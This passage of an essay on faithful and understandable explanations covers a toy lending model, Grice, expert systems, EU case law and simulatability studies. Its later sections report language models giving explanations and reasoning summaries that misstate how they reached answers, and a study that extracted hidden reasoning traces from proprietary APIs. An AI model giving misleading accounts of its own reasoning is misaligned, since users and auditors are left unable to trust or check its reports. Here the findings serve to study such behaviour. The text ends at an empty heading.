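Researchers intervene on a trained network's internals because nobody can tell from its formula that two quantities matter only through their sum. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results.

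To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one input, then replace some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. For example, the pairs triangle–triangle and triangle–square are not alike, because only the first pair matches. If researchers replace the values for the first pair with values from a run in which that pair didn't match, the network should now answer that the pairs are alike. The share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree is a measure of how faithful the algorithm is as an explanation.

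Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it agreed with the algorithm in every case. Trained networks are harder to interpret. In earlier work, the researchers couldn't match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of neurons in a trained network. The algorithm fitted only after they rotated the network's internal coordinates.

This freedom to translate can go too far. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if there are no limits on the translation. Even a simple translation can allow too much in the loan example. The first lender's score always equals 50 plus the applicant's income minus the "required income" that the second lender's program calculates. If that translation were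 allowed, the story about a required income would count as an account of the first lender's program, which never calculates one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that saying so always explains much. They think a good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in new situations, and should suit its audience's goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge.

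Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* defines degrees of agreement. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarize the distances. One example compares ordinary addition with a simpler model that handles only multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, ordinary addition gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so its average error is 4.5.

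The average would be zero for someone who only adds multiples of ten. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Geiger and colleagues think the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise scores an explanation by averaging over a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions. For a letter to Ana, the interventions that matter most are the changes she might make to her application.

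### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose the lender's letter to Ana says only "You had a missed payment." The sentence is true, but she will probably expect to get the loan once her record is clear, even if she has no mistaken beliefs about the model. In fact, she would score 46 and go to review.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how true statements can lead people to conclude something that was never said. He argued that people assume their conversation partners are cooperating, and he described what cooperation requires in a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The teacher must know that the employer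 wants more than this, so the employer concludes that the student is bad at philosophy.

Ana reasons in the same way. The lender knows she wants the loan, so she would expect the letter to mention her income if that had also kept her from getting it. The lender can point out that it never promised her approval, but her inference was reasonable.

Saying too much can mislead her as well. Grice noted that listeners may look for a point in superfluous information. If the letter listed every item on her form, including some that the model doesn't use, she might conclude that they all counted against her.

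This suggests that an explanation should leave something out only if the listener can still correctly answer the what-if questions she will go on to ask. The lender can list the changes Ana is likely to consider, work out what she would predict for each after reading the letter, and compare her predictions with the model's actual outputs. "You had a missed payment" fails this test on the first question. The same sentence would pass if Ana only wanted to know why no member of staff had reviewed her form.

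A better letter might say: "Your missed payment took 10 points off your score. Without it you would have scored 46, enough for a review but 4 points short of approval. Each extra thousand of income adds a point." Ana could then correctly predict what would happen if she cleared her record, earned more, or did both.

But the letter doesn't mention her years at her address. Two more years there, with a clear record, would also bring her to 50. She might conclude from the letter that staying makes no difference. The lender could prevent this by adding that time at her address also counts, even without saying how much. An omission does less damage when the listener knows about it, because she can ask about it instead of drawing the wrong conclusion.

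The test's weakness is that people don't ask about things they have no reason to suspect. The woman in Martens and colleagues' example might never have asked whether her sex had decided the outcome. The list therefore has to include questions she would ask if she knew what the lender had left out. The lender also shouldn't draw up the list alone, since it has an interest in omitting embarrassing questions.

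### Useful falsehoods and their limits

Some simplifications introduce falsehoods as well as omitting details. Scientists often use them. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure of many real gases well. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they help us understand because they make an important feature stand out, while their inaccuracies don't matter for the purpose at hand. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik similarly defends idealizations because they help our limited minds grasp causal patterns in a very complicated world.

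Will Fleisher applied the idea of scientific idealization to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Many explanation methods build a simple stand-in for a black-box model, one whose workings people can't follow. LIME, one of the best known, makes small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Critics object that the stand-in works differently from the model, so it offers a rationalization rather than an explanation. Fleisher replies that scientific idealizations also misrepresent their targets and still provide real understanding.

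In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the people who rely on it can't tell which cases those are. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly.

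The "stability" model shows that a simpler account can be correct everywhere. But it also supports Rudin's advice, because a lender with such an account could use it in place of the original model. Her argument applies less well to explanations that can't replace the model. "Without your missed payment, we would have reviewed your application" could be entirely correct about a black box, but it couldn't replace one because it describes only one change to one application.

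Both sides are partly right about explanations that cover many cases, as the loan model illustrates. Suppose the lender offers a rule of thumb that takes income in thousands, subtracts 10 for each missed payment, and applies the usual cut-offs, ignoring years at address.

| Case | Rule of thumb | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has just moved in | Exact | |
| Ana, if she had no missed payment | 40, review | 46, review |
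| Income Ana needs for approval with her missed payment | 60 thousand | 54 thousand |
| Ana's uncle Felix (24 thousand, 15 years, no missed payments) | 24, refusal | 54, approval |

The rule would be an excellent guide for an adviser who works only with new arrivals. It is right about clearing Ana's record, but it overstates the income she needs by 6 thousand. It would stop Felix from applying for a loan he would have got.

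Defenders of idealization can say that the lender's rule, like the gas law, is good for some purposes and bad for others. But a chemist knows that the gas law becomes unreliable when a gas is close to condensing, while Ana doesn't know where the lender's rule fails. So Rudin's objection is a serious one when an explanation doesn't state its limits. Similarly, Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations, and worse to design the description to hide a system's undesirable features. They recommend that systems let people ask for more complete descriptions, even if these are harder to follow.

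### Letting the recipient's preferences decide

Another way to shorten an explanation is to keep only the reasons its recipient considers relevant. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Selective Explanations*. Their method collects a person's views on a small sample of cases, uses them to predict which of the model's other reasons that person would find relevant, and shows those. Every reason it shows still comes from the model.

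In two experiments, people judged the sentiment of film reviews with help from an AI system. In the first, participants gave input on what the explanations should include, either by naming relevant words or by criticizing the model's reasons. In the second, the input came from a panel of similar people. Selective explanations showed promise in reducing participants' over-reliance on the AI, improving their decisions and making them view the system more favourably. Some of the benefit seems to have come from the chance to give input rather than from the selection itself.

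These results measure how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model. If a model relies on an irrelevant word, such as an actor's name, a relevance filter may remove the evidence of that reliance. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to judge the review, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

Filtering an explanation by what people consider relevant could hide important reasons for a decision. In lending, for example, most people would say that an applicant's sex is irrelevant to whether they will repay a loan. If a model used it anyway, the filter would leave it out of the explanation, although a woman who was refused a loan would have every reason to want to know. Preferences can be a sensible guide to how much detail someone wants, but the explanation needs to include unexpected reasons that changed the outcome.

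### What the EU's highest court requires

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what someone can demand when an automated assessment goes against them. A woman identified as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the company had reached this result. It gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient. The information was also hard to reconcile with the refusal, since it suggested that CK's credit standing was very good.

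A court in Vienna then had to work out what information the company still needed to give her. The expert it appointed wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

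In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so its explanation has to be faithful. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so that she can understand the decision and contest it. Under the same regulation, information addressed to children requires particular care, so the wording should depend on the audience.

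The Court said that sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company also can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason not to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to the what-if test, although the judgment leaves the court in Vienna to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in her case.

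The exact but uninformative explanation "your stability was 46" would probably not satisfy the Court, which wants people to understand which of their personal data the decision used. The Court of Justice's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the decision used those data. A bare list of data would leave Ana in much the same position as the sentence about her missed payment. The Court also requires the company to explain any difference between the assessment that led to CK's refusal and the better result it reported to her, so describing a calculation that didn't decide her case is not enough.

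Companies often omit details to protect trade secrets. The Court held that a company claiming this protection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, described the four cases, then pending, over whether and how far SCHUFA must tell people how it arrived at their scores. In October 2026, the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy, as Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data.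 The rulings drew little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concerned, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, argues that they set a dangerous course for future scoring. A court in Dresden must now decide in all four cases how much detail people will get.

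## Putting the explanation in the listener's terms

Once the lender has chosen which facts to give Ana, it has to put them into words she understands. Replacing "a coefficient of −10" with "your missed payment took 10 points off your score" doesn't change the reasons, but other rewordings can. A model may reach its output by steps that have no everyday name, and an explainer who wants to be understood may describe different steps that a person could follow. People who built expert systems argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s, and each side built programs to show that its approach worked.

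### An accurate printout that doctors couldn't use

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program explained itself by translating its own code and execution record into English. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reproduces its explanation in the case of a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. The program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set the "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

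Every line of the printout accurately described the program, but most of the steps were bookkeeping, more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The printout also showed only indirectly that the program was going to reduce the dose.

It also gave no medical reason for the reduction. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer for the program, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had used medical knowledge to write the code, but the code could work without containing it, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

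A programmer could instead write a friendly explanation of each part of the program in advance. Swartout objected that someone might later change the code and forget to change the text. If the toy lender raised the penalty for a missed payment to 15 points without updating the text, applicants would still read that it was 10.

### Enriching the system

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program itself and recorded how it did so. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke this down into more specific goals until it reached operations that a computer could run. It drew on medical facts and general principles, one of which was that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN searched its medical facts for such conditions and found high calcium and low potassium, because each can cause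 a dangerous heart rhythm that too much digitalis can also cause. When a doctor asked why the program was checking calcium, XPLAIN could answer from its record.

*Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore) describes Explainable Expert Systems, a general framework for building programs in this way. One prototype gave advice on programming style in Lisp. *Explainable Expert Systems* (Paris) follows a conversation in which the prototype recommends replacing the command "setq" with "setf". When the user asks why, it replies that the change would make the code easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, it explains that setf can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while setq works only for simple ones. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?" The program then gives two examples.

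The explanation's wording and detail change with each question, but its content always comes from the knowledge that produced the recommendation. Moore and Paris (1991) made this a condition of fidelity in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They also wanted explanations to reflect the user's knowledge and goals, and saw no conflict between the two requirements. Their system defined "generalized variable" only for users whose profiles showed they didn't know the term.

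These explanations are faithful to a program's design, which isn't quite the same as its computation for a particular patient. When the digitalis program runs, it checks the calcium level and adjusts the dose. The rule exists because of the fact about heart rhythms, but the program doesn't need to use that fact again. An explanation of the design suits a doctor who is deciding whether to trust the rule, but an engineer looking for a bug would still want the printout.

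### Explaining the system separately

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, agreed that a trace of detailed steps is better suited to the engineers who maintain a system than to the people who use it. They treated explanation as a separate problem for a separate program to solve, rather than trying to make the system's reasoning easier to present.

Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how their prototype, REX, worked:

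1. The expert system produced a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selected which clues to pass on.
3. The explanation program used its own body of knowledge to build an argument that justified those clues.
4. Another component put the argument into English.

*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) bases its case for this design partly on how human experts explain themselves. They often can't remember exactly how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suspected that this freedom was one reason people's explanations are so good. He also thought the design would let engineers use whatever method solved the problem best, since the explanation could substitute a more understandable method if the original was too complicated for a user.

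A system that does this describes reasoning it never carried out. Suppose the toy lender has a staff handbook that advises against lending to anyone who owes more than a third of their income. Ana owes 15 thousand on her car, which is 37.5% of her income, so a separate explanation program could find this rule and tell her that the lender refused her because of her debts. That reason is sensible and easy to understand. But if she paid off 5 thousand, she would owe only 25% of her income, and the formula would still give her 36 points.

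*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) asks whether such explanations deceive users. Kühn and Birk's tool, RIETO, explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. REX let designers choose how closely the explanation followed the system's reasoning, but RIETO did not use that reasoning at all. If a user asked why a plan called for a certain cutting speed, RIETO searched for rules that applied to the part and supported that speed.

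Kühn and Birk conceded that engineers need the actual trace to check that a program works correctly. They argued that users mainly want to know whether a plan is good, and that an independent argument is better for this than one biased towards the program's answer. When RIETO was unable to justify a value, it could report this to the user and list the rules that favoured a different value.

This is a good defence of getting a second opinion. A machinist can reasonably care more about whether the tool will wear out than about how the program chose the speed. But Ana wants to know what led to her refusal so that she can change it or contest it, not whether the refusal was wise. She can learn this from an independent argument only if it happens to match the formula. The better the explanation program is at finding good arguments, the more easily it can hide that the model made a decision for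 a bad reason.

Both designs also required extra work. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers had been slow to adopt Explainable Expert Systems because it made them describe their knowledge more abstractly than the program needed to do its job. REX did not change the expert system, but someone had to build a second program that repeated much of the same reasoning.

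As a compromise, Barzilay and colleagues proposed that a communication specialist design a separate vocabulary for explanations, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. They tried this with a program that recommended computer security measures. The program represented preventing damage as a relation between five things: the defence, its location, the damage, the places where the defence prevents that damage, and any other damage that would cancel the defence. The explanation vocabulary kept only the defence and the damage. "This measure prevents illegal logins" is therefore plain English and comes from the program's actual reasoning, but the reader can't learn from it alone that something else could disable the measure.

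### What a bank clerk hears in "affordability"

A single word can also imply a factor that the model doesn't use. Suppose the toy lender gives its clerks reason codes, and the code for income is "affordability". Ana asks why she didn't get the loan, and the clerk's screen shows "Refused: affordability". Income is a correct answer to her question, but a bank clerk will take "affordability" to mean that the lender weighed her debts against her income, and the formula has no term for debts.

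| Change | What the clerk would expect | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's income rises to 54 thousand | A better chance | 54 + 6 − 10 = 50, approval |
| Ana pays off her 15 thousand car loan | A better chance | 40 + 6 − 10 = 36, still a refusal |
| Cora, whom the lender approved with an income of 54 thousand, turns out to owe 60 thousand | A worse chance | 54 + 6 − 10 = 50, still approval |

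A clerk might advise Ana to pay off her car loan before she applies again, but she could spend years doing so and get the same score.

A check based on causal abstraction, which compares a simpler model with the full one under matching changes, wouldn't detect this mistake. If the lender renames income but leaves the formula alone, all the numbers still match, even though the clerk misinterprets the new name.

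Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on text highlights, distinguish two ways people use an explanation. People learn what caused what (causal attribution), and they read intentions, beliefs and purposes into the process (social attribution). If a translation system keeps translating "doctor" as male, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Similarly, the word "affordability" suggests that the lender was trying to find out whether Ana could repay the loan without hardship, and a clerk who assumes that purpose will also assume that the lender made the checks it requires.

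Jacovi and Goldberg give an example similar to the clerk's problem. Some neural networks answer a question by assembling named building blocks. Researchers had treated a diagram of those blocks as a faithful explanation because it showed exactly which ones ran. Others called it unfaithful when a block didn't do what its name suggested. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to the names, which led people to expect behaviour that the blocks didn't have.

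An explanation can mislead in this way even if it consists entirely of words from the input. Suppose a two-stage classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its second component receives only the words that the first one highlights. In the paper's example, the reviewer praises a film about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The first component could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran". If its developers had trained it to highlight the words that people would choose, it could then pass on only "disappointed", and the second component would also classify the review as negative. The highlight accurately shows what the second component received, but a reader will take it to be the reason for the classification and will not know that the first component relied on "Iran".

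Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first makes its prediction, the system then highlights words that support it, and a final step checks that those words lead to the same prediction. Readers can then take the highlighted words as evidence for the model's decision without being misled. The procedure can support this claim, but not the stronger claim that those words were the model's only reasons.

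An easier solution is for the lender to write "income", which is just as familiar as "affordability" and doesn't imply anything about debts. If no such word exists, the lender can state the limit: "We did not consider your debts." The clerk needs this more than Ana does, because Ana might take "affordability" as a vague word for not earning enough, while in banking it has a more definite meaning. An expert's vocabulary can therefore be riskier than plain language, because experts will draw more conclusions from it.

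### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Both designs have returned with language models, though usually under new names. When a model explains an earlier answer, its explanation can differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as Wick thought human experts' explanations do. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the textbook method, but researchers found a different method inside the model.

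A reasoning summary seems closer to Swartout's approach, because it starts from a record of the model's work, the chain of thought. But that record may not show how the model reached its answer, whereas XPLAIN's record showed how XPLAIN had built the program.

Anthropic and OpenAI both show summaries in place of the raw reasoning, so their customers normally can't compare the two. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning of several Claude models and found that it was about five times as long as the summary. The researchers used problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and kept only the recovered texts whose length was within 5% of the length Anthropic's system reported. They had language models look for suspicious cases and then read every summary alongside its recovered reasoning themselves.

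One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting the answer, and contained no mathematics. According to the paper, this is consistent with a weaker model summarizing a stronger model's work. The paper also reports that in 9 of 18 reasoning texts from Claude Opus, the model stated the answer before deriving it.

We can't estimate how often summaries are wrong in general from eighteen texts on competition problems. But the early answers show that a summary has to preserve when the answer appeared. If a model writes down an answer and then derives it, the derivation may justify an answer the model had already chosen. A summary that described only the derivation would be easier to follow, but it would make the answer look like the result of steps that came after it.

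Summaries can also mislead by being vague. Suppose a language model decides Ana's case and writes, "The score is 36, which means refusal, but a senior colleague recommends approval, so I will approve." A summarizer could turn this into "Weighed the score against other information on file and approved the loan." That is true, but an auditor would probably take "other information on file" to mean payslips or a bank statement. "A colleague's recommendation outweighed a low score" is shorter and just as plain, and it names the factor that changed the verdict.

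Besides testing how summaries affect users' judgement, developers could compare the summaries with the full chains of thought, since they have both. They could measure how often a summary drops a factor presented as decisive in the chain of thought, or changes the order in which the answer and the argument appeared. Outsiders can do this only for models that reveal their full reasoning.

### Explaining code to different readers

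A rewording is easier to check when the thing it describes can be read and run, as computer code can. *FaithfulPersona* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which language models explain code to users who may want to know different things about the same program, such as a student and a business manager. It pairs code samples with user profiles, and scores explanations both for faithfulness to the code and for how well they suit the user.

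Luo and colleagues also introduce DISCO, a two-stage method for balancing accuracy and tailoring, in which a model criticizes its own explanations. DISCO scored 3.7% better than Self-Consistency, a strong existing method, on a measure called Pass@5. It had a win rate of 61.08% when another language model judged how well the explanations suited their users. At least on this benchmark, explanations could be better tailored without making them less accurate.

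Pass@5 is usually the share of tasks for which at least one of five generated programs passes a set of tests. Here, it presumably measures whether a model can write working code from the explanation. Such a test would catch an explanation that gets the program's behaviour wrong, but it could miss one that describes different steps with the same results, like the toy lender's false explanation about a required income.

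The code is also separate from the model that explains it. A language model can accurately describe a sorting program to a beginner without revealing anything about how the model works. This isn't a problem for a lender that makes decisions with its simple formula and uses a language model only to write the letters, because anyone can compare a letter with the formula. If the language model also makes the decisions, the lender has no such formula to compare the letters with.

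### Sounding like an expert

Specialists may want an explanation that uses the criteria of their own field. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) calls this expert alignment and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. For example, a model could correctly predict that a patient will develop sepsis by relying on signs that doctors seldom use. An explanation that accurately reported those signs would be faithful but poorly aligned with expert reasoning.

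T-FIX covers seven tasks in medicine, astronomy and psychology. Ten experts helped to write the criteria, starting from lists that an AI research tool had compiled from the literature. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk. To score an explanation, a language model splits it into separate claims, discards those that are irrelevant or have no basis in the input, and groups the rest by criterion. It then judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all *n* claims:

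T-FIX score = (score of claim 1 + … + score of claim *n*) / *n*

"The patient is at risk because they are 72" and "The patient is not at risk because they are 37" would each earn a full point, but "The patient is at risk because they are 64" might earn only half. To validate the procedure, Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators check each of 35 explanations by hand. The annotators agreed substantially with each other, and the experts mostly agreed with the alignment labels.

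The paper describes a high score as a sign that the model "thinks like an expert". The procedure can't show this, because it examines only the input and the text of the explanation. A model trained on enough medical text could cite age and temperature even if its prediction didn't depend on them.

The scoring can even penalize an honest explanation. Suppose a model's prediction depended on a patient's age, temperature and demeanour, but only age and temperature match the experts' criteria. An explanation that makes one claim about each would score (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Leaving out demeanour would raise the score to (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, even though the prediction depended on it. A doctor would probably most want to know about demeanour, since it is the reason they would be least likely to accept.

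T-FIX is more informative when researchers have already tested the explanation against the model. Doctors could then take a low score as a sign that the model relies on things they wouldn't use. Without such a test, a high score shows only that the explanation resembles one an expert might give.

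## Testing whether the audience can predict the model better

An explanation can get a higher score for sounding like an expert by leaving out one of the model's real reasons, because this kind of scoring doesn't involve running the model. The what-if test for the lender's letter compares Ana's predictions with the model's actual verdicts, so it requires running the model. How well someone can predict a model's outputs is called simulatability.

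The test checks whether an explanation is both faithful and understandable to its audience. Ana will tend to predict wrongly if the letter gives false reasons, and her predictions won't improve if the letter is accurate but she can't follow it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful explanation because a computer can calculate every output from them, but are almost useless to a person who has to predict those outputs.

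### Predicting the next answer

In earlier tests of prose explanations, the task was to predict the output being explained. This is too easy because the explanation may reveal the output. For example, anyone can predict the decision from a letter that begins "We refused your application because". Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced the counterfactual version of the test for prose explanations, in which people read a model's answer and explanation and then predict its answers to related questions.

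In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca, and its explanation was that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it left the reader with a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

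The paper scores explanations on two measures:

precision = correct predictions / questions whose answers the explanation implies

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

"Without the missed payment, your application would have gone to review" and the full formula are both perfectly precise about the toy lender, but the first covers only one change to one application, while the formula covers every application.

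On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. When the researchers made models justify answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Rewarding models for explanations that people like might therefore not make those explanations more useful for predicting the model.

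A precision of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because readers also saw the model's original answer and might have predicted many of the other answers from that alone.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Later studies have the reader make each prediction twice:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The testers choose a related question.
3. A predictor, who can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question.
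4. The predictor makes the same prediction after also reading the explanation.
5. The model answers the related question, and the testers mark both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two predictions of how the model will answer a related question, x′. In one, P(x, y, x′), the predictor P is given the original question x, the model's answer y and the related question. In the other, P(x, y, e, x′), it is also given the explanation e. Nothing else differs, so any change in accuracy comes from the explanation.

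A predictor who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and 0 means it made no difference overall. A negative gain means predictors did better without it.

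### One text, two audiences

Suppose the lender shows the same letter to novices and experienced loan advisers, and each group predicts the verdicts on 100 changed applications.

| Readers | Accuracy without the letter | Accuracy with the letter | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Experts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 |

The same letter removes 16 of the novices' 40 errors but only 4 of the experts' 20, so its gain is 0.40 for novices and 0.20 for experts. Because the score depends on both the explanation and the audience, a report of the score is incomplete unless it describes the audience. A low gain also doesn't mean that the audience understands the model badly, since the experts still predict it better than the novices do.

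The gain becomes less stable as the starting accuracy rises. One more correct answer would raise the novices' gain by 0.025 and the experts' by 0.05.

To find out whether tailoring helps, the lender would have to write a second letter for the experts and test both letters on both groups. Suppose the second letter raises the experts' accuracy to 0.90, a gain of 0.50, but the novices' only to 0.64, a gain of 0.10. Each group then does best with the letter written for it. The test would also reveal some kinds of dishonest tailoring. If a letter falsely gave Ana's short time in her job as the reason for the decision, readers would expect a longer time there to help her, and their predictions would be wrong when the testers included that change.

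The studies described here show how much ordinary explanations help different readers. They did not compare versions of an explanation written for different audiences, so they provide only part of what the lender needs to know.

### What models' own explanations add

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including the leading models at the start of 2026. Their 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets. Six described people, and the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave a company. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. This test works with ordinary questions, unlike planted-cue tests, which become uninformative once models learn to ignore the cues.

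For the six datasets about people, the researchers paired each description with a real one that differed in at most two features. They used real descriptions because artificial changes can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five language models then made the predictions.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The average normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalized gain of about 35%. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

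To test whether reading any sensible argument for the answer would have produced the same improvement, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had joined recently, while Claude emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. The related question gave her a higher degree and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

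In all five families, models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that other models lack. The advantage is small, though. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's, so the replacement provided almost nine-tenths of the gain. The share was even higher for the other families.

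Some of the benefit may also have come from making the predictors less inclined to expect the model's answer to change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the original answer seem more settled, without revealing how the model weighs each feature.

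### Explanations that misled every predictor

All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for between 5.8% and 15.1% of the predictions, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest rate, and the strongest models had rates of around 7%. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, though their count could include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

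One example is a moral dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Both pointed out that the number of deaths was equal and argued that a car should not steer into pedestrians. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

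Anyone who believed the explanations would have predicted the opposite. A reader who saw only the first question would probably have accepted either explanation, because avoiding active harm is a familiar moral principle. The models answered each question only once, so some reversals could be due to chance, but the test still revealed a possible influence that neither explanation mentioned.

In the income dataset, misleading explanations were about as common when the related question changed a person's race, sex or age as when it didn't. They were more common when it changed education or occupation, which are obviously relevant to predicting income. These results don't support the conclusion that misleading explanations mostly hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant features.

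The average gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations by several smaller models made predictions worse. For one Gemma 3 model, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. A lender would therefore learn little from diabetes cases about how well its model's explanations work for loans.

### Stronger and weaker readers

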